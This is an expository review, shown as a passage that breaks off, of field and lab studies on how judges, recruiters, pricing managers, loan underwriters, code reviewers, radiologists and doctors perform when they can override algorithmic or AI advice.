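Judges may weigh more than risk when sentencing, which makes their overrides harder to interpret. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score as advice. The scores lengthened sentences for people rated high-risk and shortened them for people rated low-risk. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

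Age was part of the explanation, because the score counted youth as a risk while judges were more lenient with young defendants. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they regard the young as less to blame. The risk score leaves out mercy as a goal, so the judges' leniency need not mean they misread the risk.

Evidence on parole is thin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. When the criminologist Richard Berk evaluated it in 2017, he found that the forecasts did not change the overall share of prisoners the board released, but they seemed to change which prisoners got out, and there was evidence of fewer new arrests. That is a better result than Virginia's, but the evaluation measured the effect of giving the board forecasts, so it doesn't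 show whether the board did well or badly when it rejected them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the field has yet to work out when overrides help. In their view, risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Why the scores did so differently

Angelova and colleagues matched release rates, so a strict cutoff could not count against the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the county formula's recommendations unchanged, so a tool that ranks defendants well could still do worse in their comparison if its cutoff was too low.

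In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended detaining about 16 percent of defendants, and the judges detained 17 percent. Had the court followed the recommendations, it would have released slightly more people, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent instead of 15.9 percent. In Dane County, by contrast, the formula was much stricter than the judge, so some of the extra errors came from the choice of threshold rather than from the forecasts.

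The forecasts may have differed in quality too. The city had built its score from data on its own defendants and updated it several times. When Angelova and colleagues trained a modern machine-learning model on the same inputs, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 points, although the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent. A score that fits one population can do much worse on another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of nine sentencing tools in which the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 even among studies with more than 500 people.

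Separating the quality of the Wisconsin tool's forecasts from the effect of its cutoff would require comparing it with the judge at her own rate of 25 percent. Without that comparison, the trial supports only the claim that this judge did better than this formula at the cutoff the county had chosen. The cutoff mattered as much to defendants as the forecast. In the 943 cases above, the judge released 195 people without a deposit whom the formula would have asked for cash. A court that applied the recommendations automatically would have asked all 195 for cash.

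## What happened when managers and merchants could overrule software?

The verdict on the Wisconsin bail tool depended partly on how much a needless demand for cash matters compared with a missed offender, and courts have no agreed answer. For a lender, a loan that goes bad and a good loan refused both cost money, so profit determines the weight *w* that a court has to argue about. A company can also run experiments that a court would struggle to justify, such as blocking a random half of its managers' overrides for two weeks and comparing the results.

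### Recruiters and a hiring test

The best-known study of managers' overrides, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), measures job tenure instead of profit, and the overrides were not random. It covers 15 firms that hire for the same low-skilled service job, which resembles data entry or call-centre work. Turnover is expensive for these firms because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training. The firms bought an online test that rates each applicant green, yellow or red, based on questions about skills, personality and fit. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

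The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not have it yet. Workers stayed about 25 percent longer when they were hired by recruiters who had the test as advice but still made the final decision.

To measure the effect of overruling the software, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants. Suppose five greens and five lower-rated yellows apply for four jobs, and the recruiter hires three greens and one yellow. She has made two exceptions, because she hired the yellow over two greens. The maximum is 20, which she would have reached by hiring four yellows, so her exception rate is 10 percent.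 The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time, even compared with recruiters at the same location who had similar applicants. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they had information the test lacked, those who made the most exceptions should have hired the best workers.

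Selective labels are a problem here too, but some applicants passed over by a recruiter were hired at the same location in a later month, so their time in the job can be compared with that of the people chosen ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4 percent longer, and that estimate is too noisy to be strong evidence of a difference.

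The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one declined looks as if she overrode the test. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often. Recruiters might also have accepted shorter tenure to get more productive workers, but in the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. The researchers warn against applying the result to skilled jobs, where a manager may learn more from an interview, or to managers who later supervise the people they hire and can learn from their mistakes.

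### Merchants and the life of a product

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override the company's data-driven software. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77 percent.

Merchants reduced profit on mature and declining products but raised it on products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that the software has years of sales data on older products but little on newer ones, and a merchant may hear about demand from suppliers or customers before it shows up in the data. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests dividing the work accordingly, with buyers choosing which products to stock and the algorithm deciding how much of each goes to which store.

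### Zalando's discounts

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default and managers can step in. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) used two experiments to test how good people's exceptions are when they have to make them deliberately, a question Grove and Meehl had to leave open. Three of the four authors worked for the company.

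Each week the software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. It picks the discount that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. A manager who specialises in a category such as men's outdoor sportswear can deepen the discount but cannot reduce it. Her discount applies in every country, whereas the algorithm prices each country separately. Overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices and accounted for about 15 percent of revenue.

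To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment included only the half of the overrides that the company's software ranked as worst. The software ranked them by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. The researchers grouped similar products so that shoppers would not switch from a full-price boot to a similar discounted one. They then blocked the overrides in a random half of the groups, without the managers' knowledge. After 15 days, the groups with blocked overrides had prices about a third higher, sales 65 percent lower, and profit 237 percent higher than the other groups.

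The second experiment ran for 13 days on about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, the researchers blocked every override in the treated groups. The table shows the change in profit on the products that managers had tried to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Change in profit |
|---|---|
| Worst-ranked half, first experiment | +237% |
| All, second experiment | −13% (not significant) |
| Worst-ranked half, second experiment | +11% (not significant) |
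| Best-ranked half, second experiment | −32% |

Blocking all the managers' discounts did not benefit the company and may have hurt it, because the better half were worth keeping. The forecasts used to set the prices could also predict which discounts those were.

The software's own forecasts could favour a manager's price over the software's. Huelden and colleagues think this is because Zalando puts safety limits on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, and managers can go past them. Some of the managers' success may therefore come from this freedom, combined with knowledge of fashion that the algorithm lacked. Their failures are consistent with their use of one discount for every country, which is often wrong for some of them. Prices varied more between countries once the researchers blocked the overrides.

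The 237 percent is a poor guide to the usual cost of bad overrides. It is a percentage of a small base, because with the overrides in place half the products in that experiment made a profit and the other half made a loss. The second experiment tested the same kind of override and found a gain of 11 percent, with a plausible range up to about 30 percent. That gain was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the smaller sample, but a small sample does not explain so large a drop in the estimate. Two weeks is also a short test in fashion, because managers often discount to clear slow-selling stock, and a coat left unsold at full price may lose the company money later in the season.

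### Store managers and pharmacy prices

*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain gave its store managers authority over prices. The managers started using it after two months and tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Sales and revenue fell significantly, with the largest losses under less experienced managers and in stores with little competition.

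The researchers then gave similar pricing decisions to volunteers in a laboratory, who also raised prices. The volunteers raised them more when they had to click to see how demand responds to price than when the screen showed it from the start, so part of the problem was that people did not use information they could easily have had. Repeated decisions with immediate feedback seemed to reduce the bias.

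### People and software choosing borrowers

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned each loan application to a human underwriter, who decides whether to lend and on what terms, or to an automated system. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

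Random assignment avoids the selective labels problem, as it did in Dane County. But the figures are for individual loans, so they would not show whether one side earned more in total by making more of them. The experiment also did not test underwriters who could see the machine's decision and reverse it.

Humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on riskier and more complex ones. In a 2021 presentation of the study, Jansen and colleagues traced some of the gap to a conflict of interest. The lender put tighter conditions on loans worth more than 125 percent of the car's value. Lenders compete for each loan, and an underwriter can offer a risky borrower a more attractive deal just below that threshold. Human underwriters approved more loans there, to riskier borrowers and at lower interest rates. Three years later, the machine's loans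 just below the threshold had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the humans'.

### When local staff knew more

How much discretion adds depends on how good the software is. Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014) describes research by Robert Phillips, Serdar Simsek and Garrett van Ryzin on a car lender that let local salespeople negotiate away from headquarters' list prices. They estimated that negotiating raised profit by about 10 percent, and that headquarters could have earned up to 27 percent more than that by using its existing data to set a separate price for each market. The lender did not try this. The salespeople did have private information, but much of its value came from how crude the list prices were.

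People can also do better than software after a sudden change in conditions. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared car loans from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lenders were more likely to automate decisions above certain credit scores, so she compared borrowers just above those scores with borrowers just below. Before the pandemic, automated loans and loans approved by people performed about equally well. After it began, the automated loans defaulted more often.

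Human underwriters had reacted to the news by lending less against the value of the car and for shorter periods. Khoei argues that they also anticipated layoffs and discounted credit scores that pandemic relief had inflated. The automated systems were trained on data from years in which none of this happened. Lenders responded by sending only modestly more applications to people, because they had few underwriters to spare. Borrowers were not randomly assigned, and the comparison near the thresholds covers only people with fairly high scores, so this evidence is weaker than that from the lending experiment. A second comparison, between lenders that automated everything and lenders that kept some human underwriters, gave a similar result.

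The private information that helped in these studies mostly concerned something too new for the software's data, such as a growing product or a pandemic. A recruiter's impression of an applicant for a routine job was also private information, but it did not help. Firms therefore have a reason to grant discretion by type of case, because letting everyone overrule the software on every case also leads to discounts and hires that lose money.

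### Whose losses count

People agree on profit as a measure only if they share in it. If a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid and earned it $500, the lender loses $500. The applicant may lose the car she needs to get to work, but that loss doesn't appear in the lender's accounts. Using profit to set *w* therefore counts only the harm to the firm.

Some of the gains from automation came from customers paying more. Jansen and colleagues found that the automated system charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher than human underwriters did, or about $66 in the first year of a $15,000 loan. Zalando's shoppers also paid higher prices when the company blocked its managers' discounts. The higher interest was not purely a transfer to the lender, because fewer borrowers defaulted, which helped them too. But the experiments did not measure the net effect on customers, so a 10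 percent rise in profit could come with a larger or smaller gain for companies and customers combined.

Hiring raises a similar problem. Workers may stay longer because the job suits them or because they have nowhere better to go, and a firm that wants low turnover benefits either way. None of this shows that human discretion treats applicants better. People often worried that loan officers' freedom to set terms allowed discrimination against women and racial minorities.

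### The reviewer's time

Keeping a person in charge also takes up working time, and it takes more when software produces more to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

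By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI tools had written about 90 percent of them. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The share of changes with a human comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, but roughly doubled the number she approved without comment. To keep the share at 39 percent, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many changes. A rule requiring human approval of every change would not have ensured this, because reviewers could have met it with more silent approvals.

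After the mandate, AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human code review as the bottleneck and people who want a human accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

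He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as human review declined. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mild evidence that the lost reviews had been catching few serious errors. But reversals within weeks are a crude measure of quality, and the data did not cover outages, hidden defects or code that will be hard to modify later.

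## What has radiology shown about doctors working with image-reading AI?

Radiologists have worked with image-reading software since the late 1990s. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks possible cancers on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The radiologist first reads the image unaided, then looks at the marks and makes the final decision. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. Radiologists were soon using it on most American screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

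Large studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice found no benefit. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American clinics, seven of which adopted CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but radiologists did not find significantly more cancers. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings either way, and those who read mammograms both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity when they used it. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so clinics and patients may have differed in other ways, but nothing in the results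 suggests that paying for CAD led to better decisions.

Weak software could explain that failure. Newer algorithms learn from hundreds of thousands of labelled images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because the technology would outperform them within five years. If the software now reads images better than most radiologists, the question is whether its advice makes them more accurate.

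### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists, most of whom read images remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each finding on a list.

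CheXpert uses only the X-ray. A radiologist usually also has a clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which can change the diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the likely cause is pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the screen also showed the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, both or neither, and most radiologists worked under all four conditions. One group of 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare one person's readings of the same X-ray with and without the AI. For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give a probability and recommended for or against treatment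 or follow-up.

Radiology has a selective labels problem too, because doctors mostly order follow-up tests for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. Many chest conditions also have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai read every case along with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the five gave it an average probability above 50 percent, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

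The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's forecast and an average radiologist's reading would have had an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86 percent of them.

On average, seeing the AI's forecast brought radiologists' probabilities no closer to the panel's verdict, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18 percent. They also took about 4 percent longer when they saw it. Seeing the clinical history brought their probabilities 4 percent closer to the panel's verdict.

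The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt when its probability was in the middle range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. On average, extra information cannot hurt someone who uses it correctly, because she can ignore it. The losses must therefore come from how the radiologists used the forecast.

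### Two mistakes with one forecast

Agarwal and colleagues describe this with a formula for how a radiologist updates her opinion. It uses odds instead of probabilities, so that a 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and takes logarithms so that separate pieces of evidence can be added together:

log odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds from her own reading

The evidence from the AI is the amount by which its forecast should shift the odds. A person who reasoned perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both this evidence (*b*) and their own reading (*d*). The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly its full weight and the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. This underweighting is called automation neglect, while giving the AI too much weight is called automation bias.

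Automation neglect alone would make the advice less useful but not harmful, because a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. The advice did harm because the radiologists also treated the AI's forecast as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 20 percent of patients have a cloudy lung. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60 percent, while the AI gives 40 percent. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence of disease, she will raise her estimate, because 40 percent is well above the usual 20. With the weights above, she ends at 65 percent. But the AI's figure already reflects the shadow. If the AI reads images well, its 40 percent probably means that she made too much of the shadow, and she should have lowered her estimate.

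In this example, a radiologist who gave full weight to both the AI and her own reading, but treated them as independent, would reach 80 percent. So training radiologists to trust the AI more could make some of their decisions worse, unless they also learn to allow for the overlap between the AI's reading and their own.

The model predicts which readings the advice should have improved, and the experiment largely bears this out. In about 25 percent of readings, the model predicted that radiologists would move the right way without overshooting, and the advice brought them 9.5 points closer to the panel on a 100-point scale. In about 52 percent, it predicted that they would move the right way but might go too far, and they ended 3.2 points further away. In the remaining 22.5 percent, it predicted that they would move the wrong way, and they ended 4.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency,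 these changes nearly cancel. Models without the overlap mistake predicted improvement in all three groups. The researchers registered the experiment in advance but not this model, so the model deserves somewhat less confidence than the finding of no average gain.

### Who should read which X-ray?

If advice can do harm, a hospital may do better by dividing the X-rays between the AI and the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the hospital can run the AI on every image for free. Depending on the AI's probability, it then gives the image to the AI alone, to a radiologist who does not see the AI's output, or to a radiologist who does. It tries to minimise

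total cost = *m* × decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

where *m* is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient. The researchers inferred the weight on a false alarm, *w*, from the radiologists' own recommendations, and it came to about half the weight on a missed finding.

If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI alone should read almost every X-ray. At $100, paying a radiologist $10 to read each X-ray is worthwhile only if she reduces the loss by the equivalent of one missed diagnosis in every ten X-rays, and few images allow that much improvement. Radiologists should read more of the images as the cost of a miss rises, but only about 51 percent even when a miss is so expensive that their pay hardly matters. These are mainly the images on which the AI is uncertain. The AI should read the other 49 percent alone, because a radiologist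 would not improve the result.

Most of the images that go to people should go to radiologists who do not see the AI's forecast. A hypothetical radiologist who reasoned perfectly would instead read a fast-growing share of the images with the AI's help as the cost of a miss rose above $100. At $10,000, the AI would still handle 21 percent of the images alone, because she would make the same decision as the AI on those.

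Radiologists working alone had a loss equal to about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 X-rays. Dividing the X-rays between radiologists and AI in the most accurate way lowered that loss and saved $4.90 per patient in reading time. A rule requiring a radiologist to read every X-ray would forbid this division, as would a rule requiring every radiologist to see the AI's output.

These figures come from an algorithm published in 2019. A better one would presumably beat more than 78 percent of radiologists and handle a larger share of the images. If the AI correctly spotted something that all five specialists on the panel overlooked, the experiment would count it as an error. The specialists also had the clinical history, which made their verdict harder for the AI to match. The main results held when the researchers dropped ambiguous cases, lowered the threshold for counting a finding as present from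 50 percent to 30, or used the other participants' opinions as the standard. None of these standards measures whether patients would have been healthier.

The participants also knew that the patients were past cases. They agreed with the panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the images, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Lack of effort is therefore an unlikely explanation.

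### Who benefits from the advice?

About 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI's help, so a hospital might want to give it only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to identify those radiologists in advance, using 140 participants from the same experiment and 15 findings. Averaged over the findings, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better on a 100-point scale. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

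Years of experience, specialising in chest images and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI help. Skill did not predict it reliably either, although it seemed to at first. A radiologist who happens to do badly on one set of images will probably do better on the next with or without help, which makes it look as if weak readers gain most. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the gain on another, the relationship was no longer significant. However, radiologists did worse when the AI's forecast was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

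Other experiments have found better results with AI advice. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a systematic review of chest imaging, reports that doctors generally did better with AI assistance than without it. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists raised their average score from 597 to 619 with AI and cut their reading time by about 40 percent. But they all read 50 images without the AI and then another 50 with it, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants sped up as they got used to the software.

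A mammography tool described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83 to 86 percent and their specificity from 77 to 79 percent. Agarwal's experiment is larger than most studies in this literature and better designed to detect the radiologists' mistakes, but it tested one tool on one kind of image. It shows that good advice can fail to help, but does not establish how often that happens.

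One of its authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol argued for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Breast screening with real patients

Breast screening lets researchers study decisions about real patients and later learn roughly who had cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and may recall the woman for further tests. If they miss a cancer, it may cause symptoms before her next appointment. Doctors call this an interval cancer, and counting these cancers shows researchers some of the mistakes among women who were not recalled.

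The largest randomised trial is the Swedish MASAI study. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported its final results, for about 106,000 women screened in 2021 and 2022, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half the women had the standard two readers. For the other half, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of the same product, one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

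Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 with standard reading, and radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41), but the trial met its goal of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20 percent higher, since the top of the plausible range was 18 percent higher.

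Sensitivity, measured here against all known cancers, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. The raw counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* make that gain look less straightforward.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |

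Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of tumours. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in that group over the next two years. Chance aside, most of the other 65 probably correspond to tumours that went undetected in the standard group. Some of those would be found at a later screening, so the benefit of AI would be earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and finding such tumours exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

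*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, is more hopeful because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their size and type do not show how many would have grown. The trial did not report deaths, so it does not show how many lives earlier detection saved.

Other countries have had similar results outside randomised trials. The German and Danish figures below come from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The Korean figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers studies published up to 2025.

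| Programme | Cancers per 1,000 with AI | Without AI | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (463,094 women) | 6.7 | 5.7 | Stable |
| Denmark | 8.2 | 7.0 | Down about 20% |
| Korea | 5.7 | 5.0 | No significant change |

The German and Danish studies did not randomise women, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. The Korean programme normally has one reader for each mammogram, so its study shows that one reader with AI found more cancers than one without it, but not how a reader with AI compares with two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined the Korean study with two Swedish ones and found a 13 percent higher detection rate with AI, but advises against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

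MASAI is the strongest evidence that one radiologist with AI, or two for the riskiest images, can find more cancers than two radiologists without it. The AI had a different job in Agarwal's experiment, which seems to contradict this result. Radiologists there received a probability and had to combine it with their own opinion. In MASAI, the AI also decided which images got a second human reading, so some of the benefit did not depend on radiologists weighing its advice correctly. MASAI tested the AI's scores and marks together, so it is impossible to know how much each contributed.

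### AI in place of a reader

Having the AI and the radiologist read separately also avoids the problem of weighing advice. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and images the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting of radiologists even if no human reader had flagged them.

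In one trial, one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (plausible range: no difference to 9 percent more) and recalled 4 percent fewer women. AI as the only first reader found 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists (range: 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more), which the researchers accepted as no worse. Radiologists still decided in a meeting whom to recall, so the trial did not test AI making the final decision.

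In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) followed 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. Human readers first completed their usual double reading without seeing the AI's results. The AI then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. Radiologists reviewed those women's images again and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised the total by about 10 percent.

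In four of those 11 cases, the usual process had already gone to arbitration, where further readers decided not to recall the woman. The AI therefore caught mistakes that remained after two or more human opinions. People dismissed 1,290 of the AI's alarms, and 63 percent of the reviews took half a minute or less. If the AI had made the recall decision alone, all 1,290 women would have had further tests. The AI and the readers seem to complement each other, because the AI noticed things that people missed and people screened out its false alarms. The researchers do not yet know how many of the 1,290 will develop an interval cancer, since follow-up takes three years.

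The extra check added about 6 percent to the reading work. De Vries and colleagues also simulated using the AI in place of the second reader whenever it and the first reader both classed an image as clear. With a suitable threshold, this cut reading by 37 percent and recalls by 12 percent without losing any cancer that double reading had found. Combining it with the extra check kept the gain in cancers detected, left recalls about the same and reduced reading by up to 31 percent. These savings assume that readers would behave the same way if they knew the AI was the only other reader. The AI could not process about one mammogram in ten. Some of the team work for companies behind the software, although the team analysed the results separately from the vendor.

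De Vries and colleagues consulted women and screen readers about their preferences, and designed the study so that the AI supported human decisions instead of replacing them. A much larger British trial will test software in place of the second reader, with 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Euronews reported its launch in November 2026 in *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026).

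### Images that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, at least one person read every mammogram. Most evidence on letting AI clear normal images without any radiologist comes from simulations on old records. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme, in which radiologists had found 688 cancers. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10.

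| Scores the AI clears alone | Examinations no radiologist reads | Cancers the AI would have cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) |
| 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) |

With the lower cutoff, radiologists would skip about 3,700 examinations for every cancer missed. Raising the cutoff to 7 would mean one more missed cancer for roughly every 2,500 additional examinations skipped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *w* and on what radiologists do with the time saved. If they spent it on second looks at high-risk images, as in Aberdeen, they might find more cancers than the AI missed. The simulation cannot show this because it counts only cancers that radiologists found, so the AI is penalized for clearing one of those but gets no credit for spotting one they overlooked.

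*Performance across different versions* compared two versions of the product used in MASAI. The newer one gave the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent for the version in the trial. Both gave that score to about 45 percent of interval cancers, so the improvement was in recognising the cancers that people already catch.

AI can also pick out women at high risk of cancer despite a negative mammogram. It did this in the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which Hall (2026) describes in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. Among the women the software chose, those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. This comparison measures the benefit of the scan for these women, but does not show whether doctors would have chosen them less well.

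For chest X-rays, at least one autonomous product has European certification. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an opinion article arguing that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors, gives the ChestLink system's sensitivity as 99.9 percent. Evaluating the system also requires knowing what share of normal images it can clear, because software that sent every X-ray to a radiologist would have perfect sensitivity but save no work.

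## Do doctors with the last word improve on language models?

Mammography software estimates only the risk of cancer in an image. A large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text, can take a whole written case and suggest diagnoses, tests and treatments, so a doctor can consult it about almost any patient. The best-known test of how doctors use that advice is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024).

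Fifty American doctors in general medical specialties, about half of them still in training, took part in a trial in late 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4 through OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had written which answers.

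Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and doctors without it 74 percent. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 8 points better. On its own, GPT-4 scored 92 percent. Its adjusted lead over doctors without it was 16 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 30. That lead is uncertain because it rests on three runs through six cases.

The gap between 76 and 92 percent includes both good advice that doctors rejected and good advice that they never obtained, so it reflects more than the effect of giving them the last word. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the algorithm's recommendation, while these doctors had a chat window and no training in how to use it. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave the model, and only 8 of the 50 doctors used such tools every week. Some doctors may therefore never have seen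 an answer as good as the one that scored 92 percent.

### Three more comparisons

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) made the advice easier to get by having 70 doctors paste the same six cases into a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions. Twenty-seven doctors (108 completed cases) could see the model's answer before giving their own. The other 43 (146 completed cases) answered first, then pasted in their answers too, and the model replied with its own analysis and a summary of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

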